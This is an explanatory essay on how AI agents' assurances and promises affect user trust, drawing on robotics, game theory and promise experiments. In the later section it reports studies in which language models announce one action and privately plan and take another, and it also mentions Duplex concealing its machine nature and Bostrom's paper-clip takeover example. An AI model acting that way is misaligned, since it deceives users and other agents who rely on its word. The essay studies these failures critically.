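1. Value alignment, where the agent's goals match the user's. The vehicle has learned to drive by a method that avoids dangerous mistakes, and the supervisor notices that it takes fewer risks than older models.
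2. Interpretable models, which users can inspect. The vehicle chooses its moves with a decision tree. When it makes an unexpected turn, the supervisor looks at the tree and finds that the vehicle wasn't equipped to make the turn she would have preferred.
3. Human-like behaviour. The vehicle starts towards one road before taking another, and the supervisor gathers that something prevented it from using the first.
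4. User interaction. The vehicle asks the supervisor for help, and she tells it where the pursuer was last seen.
5. Self-assessment. Before it leaves, the vehicle compares the road network with ones it has met before and reports high confidence in its planning.
6. Information visualisation. A display shows the supervisor how uncertainty in the sensors might affect the mission.
7. User assessment, where the user draws her own conclusions from raw information. The speedometer shows a high speed but the vehicle isn't moving, so the supervisor realises that its wheels are spinning.

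The order is useful to designers because they have to plan integral assurances from the start but can add a speedometer later. Israelsen and Ahmed also expect integral assurances to affect users more dependably. This is plausible for value alignment, since a vehicle that drives well protects the convoy whatever the supervisor thinks of it. It is less plausible for the decision tree, since she learns nothing from it unless she opens and understands it. A speedometer she has learned to read may help her more.

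How well supplemental assurances work depends heavily on the user. Raw information works only if users can form a good enough picture of how the agent behaves, without being distracted or biased by anything else. Israelsen and Ahmed think it is reasonable to expect this of trained military personnel but not of the general public. A booking agent that showed its user a log of every page it had opened would be treating her like a trained supervisor.

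An assurance doesn't have to be honest to count under this classification. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned to make a reservation and spoke with pauses and the occasional "um". The person who answered took it for an ordinary customer. Israelsen and Ahmed use the call to illustrate how human mannerisms can win trust, though here they did so by hiding that the caller was a program. Seeming human doesn't always increase trust. Wu and colleagues had people play a game in which they trusted an opponent with coins. Players risked more coins when they believed the opponent was an AI than when they believed it was human, although both opponents were programs.

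### Assurances that lower trust

Israelsen and Ahmed borrow an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a robot built to make paper clips decides to take over the world so that it can make more. They call its behaviour "an assurance that reduced trust", and add that the robot might regain some trust if it recognised its mistake and tried to correct it. This is an odd use of "assurance" in ordinary English, because nobody would say that the robot had assured its owner of anything.

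The ordinary and engineering senses of "assurance" differ less when an agent gives a warning. A dentist can say "I can assure you this will hurt", and a booking agent can say "I can't see your calendar, so I won't know if the meeting moves." Both are assurances in the ordinary sense, because the speaker wants the hearer to believe something, even if it is unwelcome. If the user believes the agent, she becomes more confident of what it has told her and less confident that it will cancel the room if the meeting moves. She may also come to think it more honest. Ordinary speakers mean the first change when they talk of assuring someone, while an engineer might mean any of the three. Israelsen and Ahmed can accommodate this, because they ask designers to say which dimension of trust an assurance is meant to affect.

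There is good reason to count warnings as assurances, because an agent that could only raise its user's confidence would mislead her whenever it was about to fail. A designer who judged assurances by how much trust they produced would also have to approve of HAL's "very confidently". Under the engineering definition, "I can't see your calendar" is as much an assurance as "I'll cancel it", and a much better one if the agent has no access to the calendar.

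A weakness of this definition is that nobody has to stand behind an assurance the way a receptionist stands behind the rate she quotes. The paper-clip robot's owner may have many complaints, but cannot say that the robot broke its word. The definition also puts a true "The room is booked" in the same category as a false one, provided they affect the user's trust equally. Nor does it account for release. A user can tell an agent that it no longer needs to cancel the room, but if what assured her was its record of successful bookings, there is nothing to release it from.

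Philosophers who treat testimony as evidence may find this definition familiar, since they see a speaker's words as one more thing to weigh. But the definition is broader than their view, because things can affect trust without being evidence of anything.

### From an utterance to any property

Israelsen and Ahmed imagine a wheeled robot whose designer has programmed it to show users what it will do. A user might distrust it anyway because it has old tyres, or because a large tool on the front makes it look unsafe. Israelsen and Ahmed call features like these implicit assurances. The tyres may be a sensible reason for caution, but the tool may not affect how well the robot drives.

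It isn't clear from the survey whether such features are assurances. They fit the definition, because they are properties that can lower trust. But Israelsen and Ahmed also describe algorithmic assurances as programmed components "expressly designed to calibrate user trust", and say that by "assurances" they will mean only soft ones, which are meant to affect trust. Nobody fitted the old tyres or designed the paper-clip robot's conduct to do that. Even the most integral of the seven classes fits this description awkwardly, because a vehicle that has learned to drive safely does so to avoid crashing, and any effect on the supervisor is a by-product.

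The simplest solution is to call anything that can affect trust an assurance, and to keep "algorithmic assurance" for what someone has designed to calibrate trust. Designers need the narrow term to describe what they are building, and the broad one because a user may pay more attention to a vehicle's tyres than to anything the designers have built. But calling something an assurance in the broad sense is not very informative by itself, because almost any property of an agent, even its colour or name, could affect somebody's trust. It matters more which users the property affects and whether it raises or lowers their trust.

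The change in scope also affects what it means for an assurance to fail. A promise can be broken and still be a promise. On the engineering definition, a property must be able to affect someone's trust to be an assurance, and one that does affect trust qualifies even if it badly misleads the user. It can fail only by missing a further aim, such as getting the user to rely on the agent to the right extent.

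| Sense of "assurance" | Who gives it | What it covers | Effect on confidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling someone that something is so ("The room is booked") | A speaker who accepts responsibility for its truth | A statement | Meant to raise confidence in the statement | The statement is false, or the speaker had no grounds for it |
| Promising to act ("I'll cancel it") | A promisor | The promisor's own future action | Meant to raise confidence that the promisor will act | The promisor doesn't act |
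| Hard assurance | Engineers or certifiers | Evidence on whether a system meets its specification | Can raise or lower it | The evidence is flawed, or the specification leaves out something the user needs |
| Soft assurance, as designed | A designer, through the agent | A signal meant to affect trust and behaviour | Can raise or lower it | The user relies on the agent too much or too little |
| Any property that affects trust | Possibly nobody | Anything about the agent, including its appearance | Can raise or lower it | It can't, unless someone adds an aim for it to miss |

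### How a robot can estimate its own chances

Israelsen, Ahmed and their colleagues have developed one designed assurance, which they call machine self-confidence, in enough detail for a robot to calculate it. It is a number that represents how well the robot is likely to do a task, given the limits of its knowledge and planning. The name doesn't imply that the robot feels anything. In an earlier version by Hutchins and colleagues, experts had to assign the values by hand. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) explains that a robot can now generate them itself, so experts don't have to anticipate every situation it might meet.

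The full name is Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, because it breaks confidence down into factors. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) describes the aim as assessing where and when the approximations in an agent's decision-making are likely to break down. Israelsen and colleagues illustrate the five factors with a driverless truck that has to deliver doughnuts before a motorcycle gang steals them:

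- Alignment with the user's intent concerns whether the truck has correctly understood what the dispatcher wants.
- Model validity concerns whether the roads and the gang behave as the truck's model predicts.
- Solver quality concerns whether the truck's planning method finds a good enough route in the time available.
- Outcome assessment concerns whether the truck is likely to deliver the doughnuts to the dispatcher's standard, even with a good plan.
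- Past experience concerns how the truck did on similar deliveries.

So far they have worked out how to compute only solver quality and outcome assessment. The gaps matter because a hotel agent that had mistaken the 12th for the 21st could correctly calculate that it was very likely to complete the booking, even though the booking would be for the wrong date.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used outcome assessment in a simpler task. A simulated robot crosses a grid to reach a goal. It loses 1 point for every move, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and loses 100 for driving into a crater, which ends the task. Patches of debris can push it off course at random, so the same plan can succeed or fail. Before setting out, the robot simulates the task 100 times and compares its scores with the lowest acceptable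 score, which the experimenters set at zero.

Suppose the robot reaches the goal in 80 simulations, after 40 moves each time, and scores 60. In the other 20 it drives into a crater after 20 moves and scores −120. The formula that Israelsen and colleagues give, in its simplest form, then works as follows:

1. Average the amounts by which the runs beat the minimum, counting runs below it as zero. This gives 0.8 × 60 = 48.
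2. Average the amounts by which the runs fall short, counting runs above the minimum as zero. This gives 0.2 × 120 = 24.
3. Divide the difference between these averages by their sum. This gives (48 − 24) / (48 + 24), or about 0.33.

The result lies between −1 and 1, and is zero when the average gain equals the average shortfall. It isn't the probability of success. If the user wouldn't accept less than 24 points, the average gain would be 0.8 × 36 and the average shortfall 0.2 × 144. Both equal 28.8, so the robot's self-confidence would drop to zero, although it would still reach the goal 80% of the time.

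Israelsen and colleagues object to reporting the average expected score, even though a robot that plans in this way usually calculates it already, because averages hide risk. A robot that is certain to score 10 has the same average as one with an even chance of gaining 1,000 or losing 980. If the minimum is zero, the formula gives the first robot a self-confidence of 1 and the second about 0.01.

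The top of the scale is less informative. The formula gives a score of 1 whenever no run falls short of the standard, even if every run beats it by a single point, yet Israelsen and colleagues interpret a 1 as certainty that the agent will greatly exceed the standard. The simulations can also miss rare failures. A robot that drives into a crater once in 200 attempts has about a 60% chance of completing 100 simulations without a failure, and would then report a score of 1. Mistakes in the robot's model are more serious. If its map leaves out a crater, it will drive safely across that spot in every simulation.

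### Do these reports help people?

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online to guide these robots. Participants could let the robot drive, drive it themselves, or abort the task. They began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. The small penalty for taking over resembles the effort a user spends when she rings the hotel to check her agent's work.

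The interface turned the robot's score into one of five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence in reaching the goal. Some participants saw phrases based on the score, while others saw phrases chosen at random. Everyone also did some tasks without seeing any phrase. Some participants had robots that followed their plans, and others had robots that made random moves half the time.

Participants lost significantly fewer robots with calculated reports than with no report, a moderate effect of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also aborted more tasks. But the reports only slightly raised their stated trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) and reliability (p = 0.25), and neither increase was statistically significant. Good driving raised stated trust much more, by about one standard deviation.

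These results support the argument for looking at what people do, since a survey alone would have suggested that the reports made little difference. Aborting carried a smaller penalty than losing the robot, so the extra aborts were not necessarily disuse. For a participant who saw no safe way to drive by hand, aborting was the better choice whenever a crater was more than 60% likely. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire, which covered performance, may not have captured what participants thought of the robot's ability to assess itself. When a robot correctly predicts its own failure, someone could reasonably trust it less as a driver but more as a source of information.

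The study is weaker evidence that the reports helped by being accurate. The main comparison was between calculated reports and no reports. It left out the random phrases, so any message about confidence might have made participants more careful. The significance tests also appear to treat each task as independent, although each participant did several, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

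Conlon and the same colleagues reported a more favourable result for trust later that year in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022). In that study, a robot's reports improved performance, helped people choose when to let it drive, and increased their trust. The two papers agree about performance, but the effect on trust seems less certain.

A report that is accurate at the start can also become out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) developed a method for updating it during the task. The robot keeps comparing its observations with its model's predictions and uses a quick statistical test to decide when to reassess its chances. They tested the method on a simulated delivery. A hotel agent could use something similar, because "I'll cancel it" might be reasonable on Monday but misleading if left uncorrected on Thursday,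 after the agent has lost access to the calendar.

Self-confidence is harder to calculate for an agent built on a language model. The robot in the grid had a complete list of positions and moves, the chance that each move would go wrong, and a score for every outcome. Israelsen and colleagues think that other kinds of agent could use their approach if they had equivalent information, but an agent booking a hotel isn't given the probability that the payment page will time out. A language model can also write "I'm 90% sure the booking will go through" without simulating anything.

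The deployer could still test such forecasts by recording them and counting how often the bookings succeeded. If only 60 of 100 bookings that the agent rated at 90% went through, it would be overconfident. Correcting the average wouldn't be enough, because an agent that gave every booking a 60% chance might be perfectly calibrated, but its user still wouldn't know which bookings to check.

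## When an assurance gives a user good reason to trust

An assurance supports trust only to the extent that an agent that will do the task is more likely to give it than one that won't. If an agent answers "I'll do it" to every request, its user can't tell from this which tasks it will do. An agent that gives every booking a 60% chance of success has the same fault.

### A test for any assurance

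Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, quantifies this. Suppose the hotel user knows from experience that 70% of agents would cancel the room if her meeting moved. Suppose also that 95% of those agents say "I'll do it" beforehand. How far the words should change her mind then depends on how often the agents that wouldn't cancel say them too.

Suppose that 700 out of 1,000 agents would cancel, and 665 of those promise to. Of the 300 that wouldn't cancel, 270 (90%) also promise to. In total, 935 agents make the promise and 665 would keep it, so hearing it should raise a user's confidence from 0.70 to about 0.71. If only 10% of the agents that wouldn't cancel made the promise, that would be 30 agents instead of 270. Then 665 of the 695 agents that promise would keep their word, and her confidence should rise to about 0.96.

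Statisticians summarise the difference with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier an agent that will perform is to give the assurance than an agent that won't. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, in one case and 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, in the other. Multiplying the user's starting odds of 7 to 3 by this ratio gives her new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged, even if the assurance is solemnly worded.

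A user can also learn from the absence of a promise. An agent that doesn't promise has about an 11% chance of cancelling if agents that won't cancel rarely promise, but a 54% chance if nearly all of them do.

These differences can change what the user should do. Suppose a wasted booking costs $200, the meeting has a one in four chance of moving, and she would pay $10 to avoid setting her own reminder. If her confidence in the agent should be 0.71, relying on it will cost her about $14 on average, so she should set the reminder. If it should be 0.96, the average cost is about $2, so she can skip the reminder.

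A user will rarely know how often agents had promised to do the tasks they failed at. She can't work this out from the fact that an agent kept 71% of its promises, because it might also have done 71% of the tasks it made no promises about. A deployer could find out by giving the agent many tasks, including some it can't do, and counting how often it promises to do the ones it can and the ones it can't.

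A promise can fail this test and still bind, as the case of the Profligate Pal suggests.

### When words that cost nothing can inform

A self-interested agent may have a reason not to say "I'll do it" when it won't, because a misinformed user may do something that is bad for the agent as well. Farrell and Rabin (1996) make this argument about speakers and listeners in general in *Cheap Talk*. Economists use that term for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Some of them have concluded that a self-interested speaker has no reason to tell the truth in such messages, but Farrell and Rabin think this confuses having no direct effect on payoffs with having no effect at all, since the listener acts on what she hears.

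Farrell and Rabin imagine a company, Rayco, that must give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks each equally likely. If she would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it, she and Rayco want the same match, so she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability either way. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and Rayco should ignore it. With the payoffs in their example, Rayco does best to give her the undemanding job. If Sally does have high ability, she loses out despite telling the truth, because nothing she can say distinguishes her from a Sally who is lying.

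An honest booking agent could be in the same position. If a travel site earns the same from every rate, its agent has no motive to mislead the user about refunds. But if the site earns more when she believes a rate is refundable, the agent would say "It is refundable" whether or not that was true, so she should check the hotel's terms.

Most conflicts of interest are only partial. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a well-informed sender whose message guides a receiver's choice, where the choice affects both of them. They looked for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing its own strategy alone. In every equilibrium the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the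 proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, but the theorem stands.)

Suppose the best amount for a user to spend on a room in an unfamiliar city is equally likely to be any figure from $100 to $200. A booking site's agent knows the figure. The site earns commission and would like her to spend $10 more than the best amount. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between what she spends and what that side prefers.

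An exact recommendation can't be trusted, because the agent would add $10 if the user took the figure at face value and $20 if she subtracted $10. But two vague messages can be trusted. "It's a cheap area" means the best figure is below $130, and she responds by spending $115. "It's an expensive area" means it is above $130, and she spends $165. When the best figure is $120, the site would like her to spend $130, which is closer to $115 than to $165, so the agent does better to truthfully call the area cheap. When the best figure is exactly $130, the site would like her to spend $140, which is $25 from either amount, so either message serves the site equally well.

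With this much conflict, the agent can use at most two informative messages in equilibrium. It could use up to seven if the site wanted her to overspend by only $1, but at $25 or more she would have no reason to believe anything the agent said about prices.

An assurance can be uninformative even when the speaker and listener have the same interests. Farrell and Rabin point out that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message, so it doesn't matter what the speaker says. They think this is absurd for people who share a language, since listeners normally start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask "Why would she want me to think that?" Ignoring assurances is less absurd for a user who has heard "I'll take care of it" from many agents that didn't. If she stops listening, the deployer also has less reason to make the promises accurate.

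That question about motives is less useful when the speaker is a language model. Sally chooses her words to get a job, but she knows her own ability. A booking agent may write "I'll cancel it" because helpful replies usually end that way, and it may have no information about whether any process will be running next Thursday to do it. Even if its interests and the deployer's matched the user's perfectly, the sentence would give her almost no evidence that the cancellation will happen.

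### Making a broken promise expensive

A speaker whose interests conflict with the listener's can make a promise believable by arranging to lose something if the promise is broken. Economists call this bonding, and *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) includes it in a theory of agency costs. Someone who hires an agent (the principal) can pay to monitor the agent. The agent can also pay to guarantee its own good conduct, for example by agreeing to compensate the principal for any harm. Any loss that remains after both is also part of the cost of having someone else act for you.

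A purely self-interested party's promise is credible if the expected penalty for breaking it, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, is at least as large as the gain. Suppose a travel site earns a $30 commission on a user's hotel booking unless its agent cancels the booking. The site promises to pay her $100 if the agent fails to cancel when it should. Only one user in four notices such a failure and can prove it, because the others assume they missed the hotel's deadline. The expected penalty is therefore $25, less than the $30 the site would gain, so she shouldn't rely on the promise if the site cares only about money. Raising the payment to $120 would bring the expected penalty to $30, enough to make the promise credible. So would keeping the payment at $100 and giving users a clear record of what the agent did, if 30% of them could then notice and prove a failure.

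By the Bayesian test, the bond makes the promise better evidence. A site that meant to let bookings stand would gain nothing by offering the $120, so such sites have reason to stop making the promise. A reputation can also serve as a bond, as in Maitra and Nolan's account of testimony, but only if users find out about failures and can switch to an alternative.

A penalty can't give an agent an ability it lacks. If the booking agent has no access to the calendar, a site that doesn't know this might sincerely offer the $120. The user could at least claim compensation, and after paying a few times the site would have a reason to find the fault. But because the site pays, the penalty gives the language model itself no incentive unless losing the money somehow affects what the model does. This is one of the difficulties for schemes that make agents post collateral.

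### Why people keep promises that cost them money

People often keep promises that fail the bonding condition. In *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), pairs of strangers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played a game once for real money. Player A could stay out, which gave each player $5, or come in and let player B choose whether to roll a die. If B didn't roll, B got $14 and A got nothing. If B rolled, B got $10 and A got $12, unless the die came up 1, in which case A got nothing. B therefore gained $4 by not rolling and risked no penalty, because a player A who got nothing couldn't tell whether B had rolled and couldn't have punished B anyway.

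In some sessions B could first send A a handwritten note. This should make no difference to selfish players, but 67% of B's rolled when they could write, compared with 44% when they couldn't. In a version where staying out paid each player $7, the figures were 49% and 25%. Notes from A to B had no such effect, with 39% of B's rolling after they received one.

Charness and Dufwenberg then sorted B's notes by whether they contained a promise or other statement of intent. Of the 48 B's who had made one, 38 rolled (79%), compared with 14 of the 43 who had written something else or nothing (33%). Among the players who received the notes, 79% came in after a promise and 37% otherwise.

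In these counts, about 73% of the B's who rolled had promised to, compared with 26% of those who didn't roll, so the likelihood ratio for the Bayesian test is 2.85. If a promise from the hotel user's agent were as informative, it should raise her confidence from 0.70 to about 0.87. The promises may be informative partly because B's who already meant to roll were more likely to write one. That makes no difference to A, who only needs to know what B will do. But prior intentions can't be the whole explanation, since more B's rolled when they had the chance to write.

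*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind rerun, meant to rule out that B's kept their promises to look good to the experimenters. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so being watched doesn't seem to explain the effect. The paper calls this strong evidence, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than that.

Charness and Dufwenberg's own explanation is that people feel guilty about disappointing others' expectations. In their model, B's guilt at not rolling equals $10 multiplied by B's sensitivity to guilt and by how confident B thinks A is that B will roll. B rolls if this exceeds the $4 at stake. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.5 rolls only if they think A is more than 80% confident. A promise helps by making B think A is more confident. This is close to Scanlon's theory, in which promises also bind because of the promisee's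 expectation. In every version of the game, B's who rolled attributed more confidence to A's than B's who didn't. But this may be because people who intend to roll assume that others can guess it.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the promise from the expectation. He ran six sessions in Jena, Germany, each with 32 students who played eight rounds with different partners. Two students exchanged short messages, usually promising to roll. The computer then picked one of them to decide, with the same payoffs as before but in euros. In half of the pairs it also swapped the other student for someone from another pair. Only the deciding student knew about the swap and could read what the new partner had been promised by their previous partner.

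The new partner in such a case had typically received a promise from another student and expected it to be kept. Students who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they still faced the person they had promised, but only 54% of the time when they faced someone who held another student's promise. They thought both kinds of partner were about equally confident that the promise would be kept, so a wish to avoid disappointing expectations doesn't explain the difference. Promisors were also about as likely to roll for a new partner who had received no promise (52%) as for one who had.

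Because the computer randomly chose whom to swap, the drop from 73% to 54% can't be due to honest people making more promises. The result rests on only six independent sessions, as Vanberg acknowledges by running his main tests on session averages. The students' beliefs about what their partners expected also still predicted whether they rolled, so guilt about disappointing those expectations may play some part. But the experiment is good evidence that people care about having given their own word to a particular person, as the normative-power view of promising suggests they would.

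It also suggests that handovers carry a risk for users. A night porter who finds a note that the receptionist promised to hold a room is in the position of a swapped student. Unlike the student, the porter has an employer, who can make up for the weaker motive with rules. If one AI agent promises to cancel a booking and another takes over the case, the user likewise has to rely on whatever arrangements the deployer has made for passing promises on.

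### Models that break announcements in games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six standard games of this kind for three to five players. The prompt gave the model the rules, the goal of maximising its final payout, what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced. The model then chose its real action in private. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

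In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, everyone splits the bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. With five diners, someone who announces "cheap" and orders "expensive" gets an extra $5 of enjoyment and pays $1.20 more, so she gains $3.80. The other four lose $1.20 each, or $4.80 in total. Models took chances like this to profit at the group's expense 38.4% of the time on average, compared with 72.9% when they could profit without harming the group.

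Nobody would object to many of these harmless departures. In the Weakest Link game, players choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives $3 times the lowest effort in the group minus $2 times their own. If another player has announced 0, a model that keeps its announcement of 5 loses $10 and helps nobody. Shi and colleagues' average covers every possible combination of announcements, including ones like this.

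The models also hadn't written the announcements. Shi and colleagues assigned them so that every model would face the same temptations, and they argue that models which deviate from assigned commitments would probably deviate from their own too. That is doubtful, since people don't feel bound by promises that others make for them, as Vanberg's students showed. If every announcement came up equally often, a model that ignored its announcement and always chose the same action would depart from it half the time in the three games with two possible actions and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six, or about 67% of the time on average. Most of the models departed from their announcements between 54% and 68% of the time, so they may have given the announcement little weight when working out which action had the highest payoff.

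Shi and colleagues' analysis of the models' reasoning fits this reading. They had GPT-5.1 score 20,428 broken announcements for signs of awareness. The scale ran from not mentioning the announcement to discussing the strategy of breaking it. For most models, the majority of breaks scored low. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and a model may leave out something that affected its choice.

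In July the same group reported experiments in which models wrote their own announcements (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *When Agents Lie*). Groups of five agents played the six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted the others. Because the plan came first, the researchers could check whether an agent that acted against its announcement had planned to do so before making it.

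Agents that broke an announcement had usually planned to do so when they made it. In the conditions with the most breaking, more than 90% of broken announcements had contradicted the agent's private plan from the start. But in a game where somebody has to volunteer at a personal loss, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaks. The prompts may have encouraged planned deviation by requesting the intended action and the intended announcement separately, which suggests that the two might differ, and by showing the agent its private plan again just before it acted. Shi and colleagues also note that a written plan may not reflect what produces a model's choice.

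How often the agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate of breaking | Highest rate of breaking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

The payoffs explain some of this. In the Weakest Link game, a player who announces an effort of 5 and is believed does best to keep her word, because if everyone else puts in 5, she earns the most, $5, by doing the same. In the Diner's Dilemma, ordering the expensive dish pays an extra $3.80 whatever the others order. But the payoffs can't explain why groups of Llama agents usually announced "expensive" and then ordered "cheap". They broke 98.4% of their announcements and still earned almost the $3 each they would have got if everyone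 had ordered the cheap dish.

Announcements sometimes became more honest with repetition. When Claude and GPT agents dined together, about 90% announced "cheap" in the first round but ordered "expensive". Within a few rounds they were truthfully announcing "expensive". Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, even though they kept ordering the expensive dish and earning $2. They had come to trust each other's announcements rather than trust each other to cooperate.

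A lone Llama agent did badly among agents that broke their announcements. It tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. Among four Claude agents, it earned 2 cents a round when it announced first, while they earned $2.62 each. Announcing last didn't help, even though it could then see all the others' announcements. The gap didn't close within ten rounds.

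### From other players to users

None of these games includes a user. The other players are rivals or partners whose payoffs the model was not told to care about, whereas a booking agent is normally told to help the person it is talking to. Shi and colleagues warn against citing their rates as estimates for deployed systems. It is also unfair to compare the models' rates with the 73% and 79% of human promisors who rolled, because the people chose their own promises and nobody told them to maximise their winnings.

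The simplest way for a promise to a user to fail is that the agent can't carry it out. An agent that has said "I'll cancel it" may have no way to do so. The games also leave this out, because a player who has announced "cheap" can always order the cheap dish. A study of temptation therefore can't measure how often agents promise things they are unable to do.

The experiments do show that a model may not do what it said it would, and that good conduct in one setting is a poor guide to conduct in another. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word in all 1,000 of its Weakest Link decisions but broke it in most of its Volunteer's Dilemma decisions. A user who has seen an agent reliably cancel rooms should therefore not readily assume that it will keep a promise that conflicts with the deployer's instructions. If a travel site told its agent to maximise revenue, the user would be much more like another player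 in these games.

They bear more directly on agents that deal with each other. If the user's agent negotiates with a hotel's agent, "We'll hold the rate until Friday" is an announcement from another player. Her agent may take it as binding, as Llama seemed to, and tell her the rate is safe. Its assurance would be honest but no more reliable than the hotel's cheap talk.

### How users respond to a machine's word

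Whether a user trusts an assurance is a separate question from whether it gives her good reason to. Someone who applies habits learned from people to an AI agent may go wrong even if those habits are sound. If agents that won't perform say "I'll do it" 90% of the time, a user who hears those words should have 0.71 confidence that the agent will perform. If she treats the words as if a player in Santa Barbara had written them, her confidence will be 0.87. Relying on the agent then seems to cost her only about $6.50 on average, so she skips the $10 reminder that she ought to set.

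Such mistakes are hard to measure. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 experimental papers on people's trust in AI systems. They define trust as an attitude that includes positive expectations and arises when a person is vulnerable, meaning that she has something to lose. Many experiments didn't include all of these elements, so they may have measured something else. Someone who accepts a machine's advice on a quiz with nothing at stake might only be saving effort. Vereschak and colleagues recommend giving participants something to lose, paying attention to how the system is introduced, because first impressions affect trust, and letting people use it long enough for their trust to develop.

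Their survey covers systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. A user who delegates a booking is more exposed, because she may never look at the outcome. She is more like the participants in Conlon and colleagues' experiment, who could leave the driving to the robot. A study of promises would need to record what people do, as that experiment did, not just how much trust they report.

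The Bayesian test also suggests that experiments on confident wording should check when the agent uses it. If people rely more on "I'll definitely cancel it" than on "I should be able to cancel it", the firmer wording could help or harm them, depending on how often the agent succeeds after each. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 tasks out of 100, says "definitely" before 56 of the successes and 6 of the failures, and hedges otherwise. A user should then be about 90% confident of success when she hears "definitely" and about 37% confident when she hears the hedge, so she is right to rely more on the firm wording. If the agent instead says "definitely" before 63 of the successes and 27 of the failures, her confidence should be 70% with either wording, and if she relied more on the firm one she would be responding to style.

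The same goes for what an agent says after it has failed. "Sorry, I'll get it right next time" is informative if the agent says it mainly when something has changed, such as when it has regained access to the calendar. The image generators that apologised for drawing an elephant and then drew another would have apologised whether or not anything had changed. A user deciding whether to give the agent another booking learns more from "I've reconnected to your calendar", as long as the agent says this only when it's true.

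## Promises as formal commitments, and how AI agents handle them

By the 1990s, computer scientists were designing systems in which programs owned by different companies ordered goods and passed work to one another. Each program had to keep track of its obligations to the others, so computer scientists came to treat a promise as a record with a few fields. Researchers now use such records to test whether agents built on language models promise things they can't do, and whether they can identify who may cancel a promise.

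### A promise as a record

In older AI research, a commitment was a single program's attachment to a belief or a course of action. Singh recalls the "least-commitment" planners of the 1970s, which kept as many options open as they could for as long as they could. In research on multi-agent systems, a commitment is instead something that one party owes another. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, a set of course slides, writes it as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), which means that the debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent comes true. The hotel promise becomes:

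C(booking agent, user, the meeting moves, the agent cancels the room)

Some earlier languages for messages between programs defined a promise by the sender's state of mind, so a program that promised to do something was committed to intending to do it. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) points out that nobody can check a program's intentions without knowing its inner workings, which is often impossible. But anyone who sees a promise can check whether the sender does the task. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti, in *A commitment-based approach to agent communication* (2004), use commitments to define what messages mean in open systems. Programs by independent developers, such as a travel site's agent and a hotel's booking system, come and go in these systems and need a shared standard.

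A commitment changes state as events happen. The table shows this for the hotel promise, using Singh's operations and the life cycle in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*.

| Event | In the hotel case | State of the commitment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The agent says "I'll cancel it if the meeting moves" | Active, but conditional |
| Detach | The meeting moves to the 13th | Active, and the agent now owes the cancellation |
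| Discharge | The agent cancels the room | Satisfied |
| Cancel, once detached | The meeting has moved and the agent drops the task | Violated |
| Cancel, while conditional | The agent drops the task before the meeting moves | Terminated |
| Release | The user says "Keep the room whatever happens" | Terminated |
| Antecedent fails | The meeting takes place on the 12th | Expired |
| Suspend | The user says "Hold off until I've asked my boss" | Pending |
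| Delegate | Another agent takes over the promise | Still active, with a new debtor |
| Assign | A colleague takes over the trip | Still active, with a new creditor |

The word "cancel" is confusing here because it can apply to the room or to the commitment. An agent that promised to cancel a room discharges its commitment by doing so. If it cancels the commitment instead, it drops the promise and the room stays booked.

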